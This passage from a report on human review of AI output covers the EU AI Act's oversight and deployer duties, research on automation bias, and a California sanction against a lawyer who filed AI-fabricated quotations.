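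The strongest reply is that an organisation can test review before relying on it. Green largely agrees. He says it is an open empirical question whether better design can improve review, and he considers cognitive forcing promising, though he doubts that training or design can remove the flaws entirely. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing both the algorithm and its human oversight, provide evidence that the oversight works, and get approval after public review. His argument therefore applies most strongly to review that nobody has measured, as in most of the offices and hospitals discussed so far.

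### What the rules require

The current wording of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls automation bias), interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

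Article 14 does not apply yet. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Whether a drafting tool counts as high-risk depends on its use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants.

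Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof and assume that is enough.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act overemphasizes the developer and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Even if it is enforced, awareness may achieve little, since the students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail and still followed many of its wrong instructions.

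None of these provisions explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. Yorke, who also analysed 37 UK and EU documents, found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave organisations to make important decisions about how to carry out and evaluate review. The Act does require developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and a regulator could argue that "effective" oversight needs evidence as well. Non-binding UK guidance comes closest to a planted-error test, recommending that organisations test whether non-technical users can spot hallucinations.

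California's courts already require lawyers to read the authorities they cite and determine that those authorities support the point. In *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer said that his office followed the State Bar's guidance on AI and had a procedure for human checks against primary sources. The court replied that the procedure would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had checked every quotation, because the guidance requires a *lawyer* to review AI output before it goes to a court. It added that the quotations should have made him suspicious, since they stated exactly what he wanted to argue and he had not found them in his own earlier research. The court ordered him to pay $1,500.

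The ruling settles who must check, but it does not require a firm to show that its lawyers' checks catch errors. In this case, the opposing side found the problem and asked for sanctions. The lawyer then waited more than three months to withdraw the false statements.
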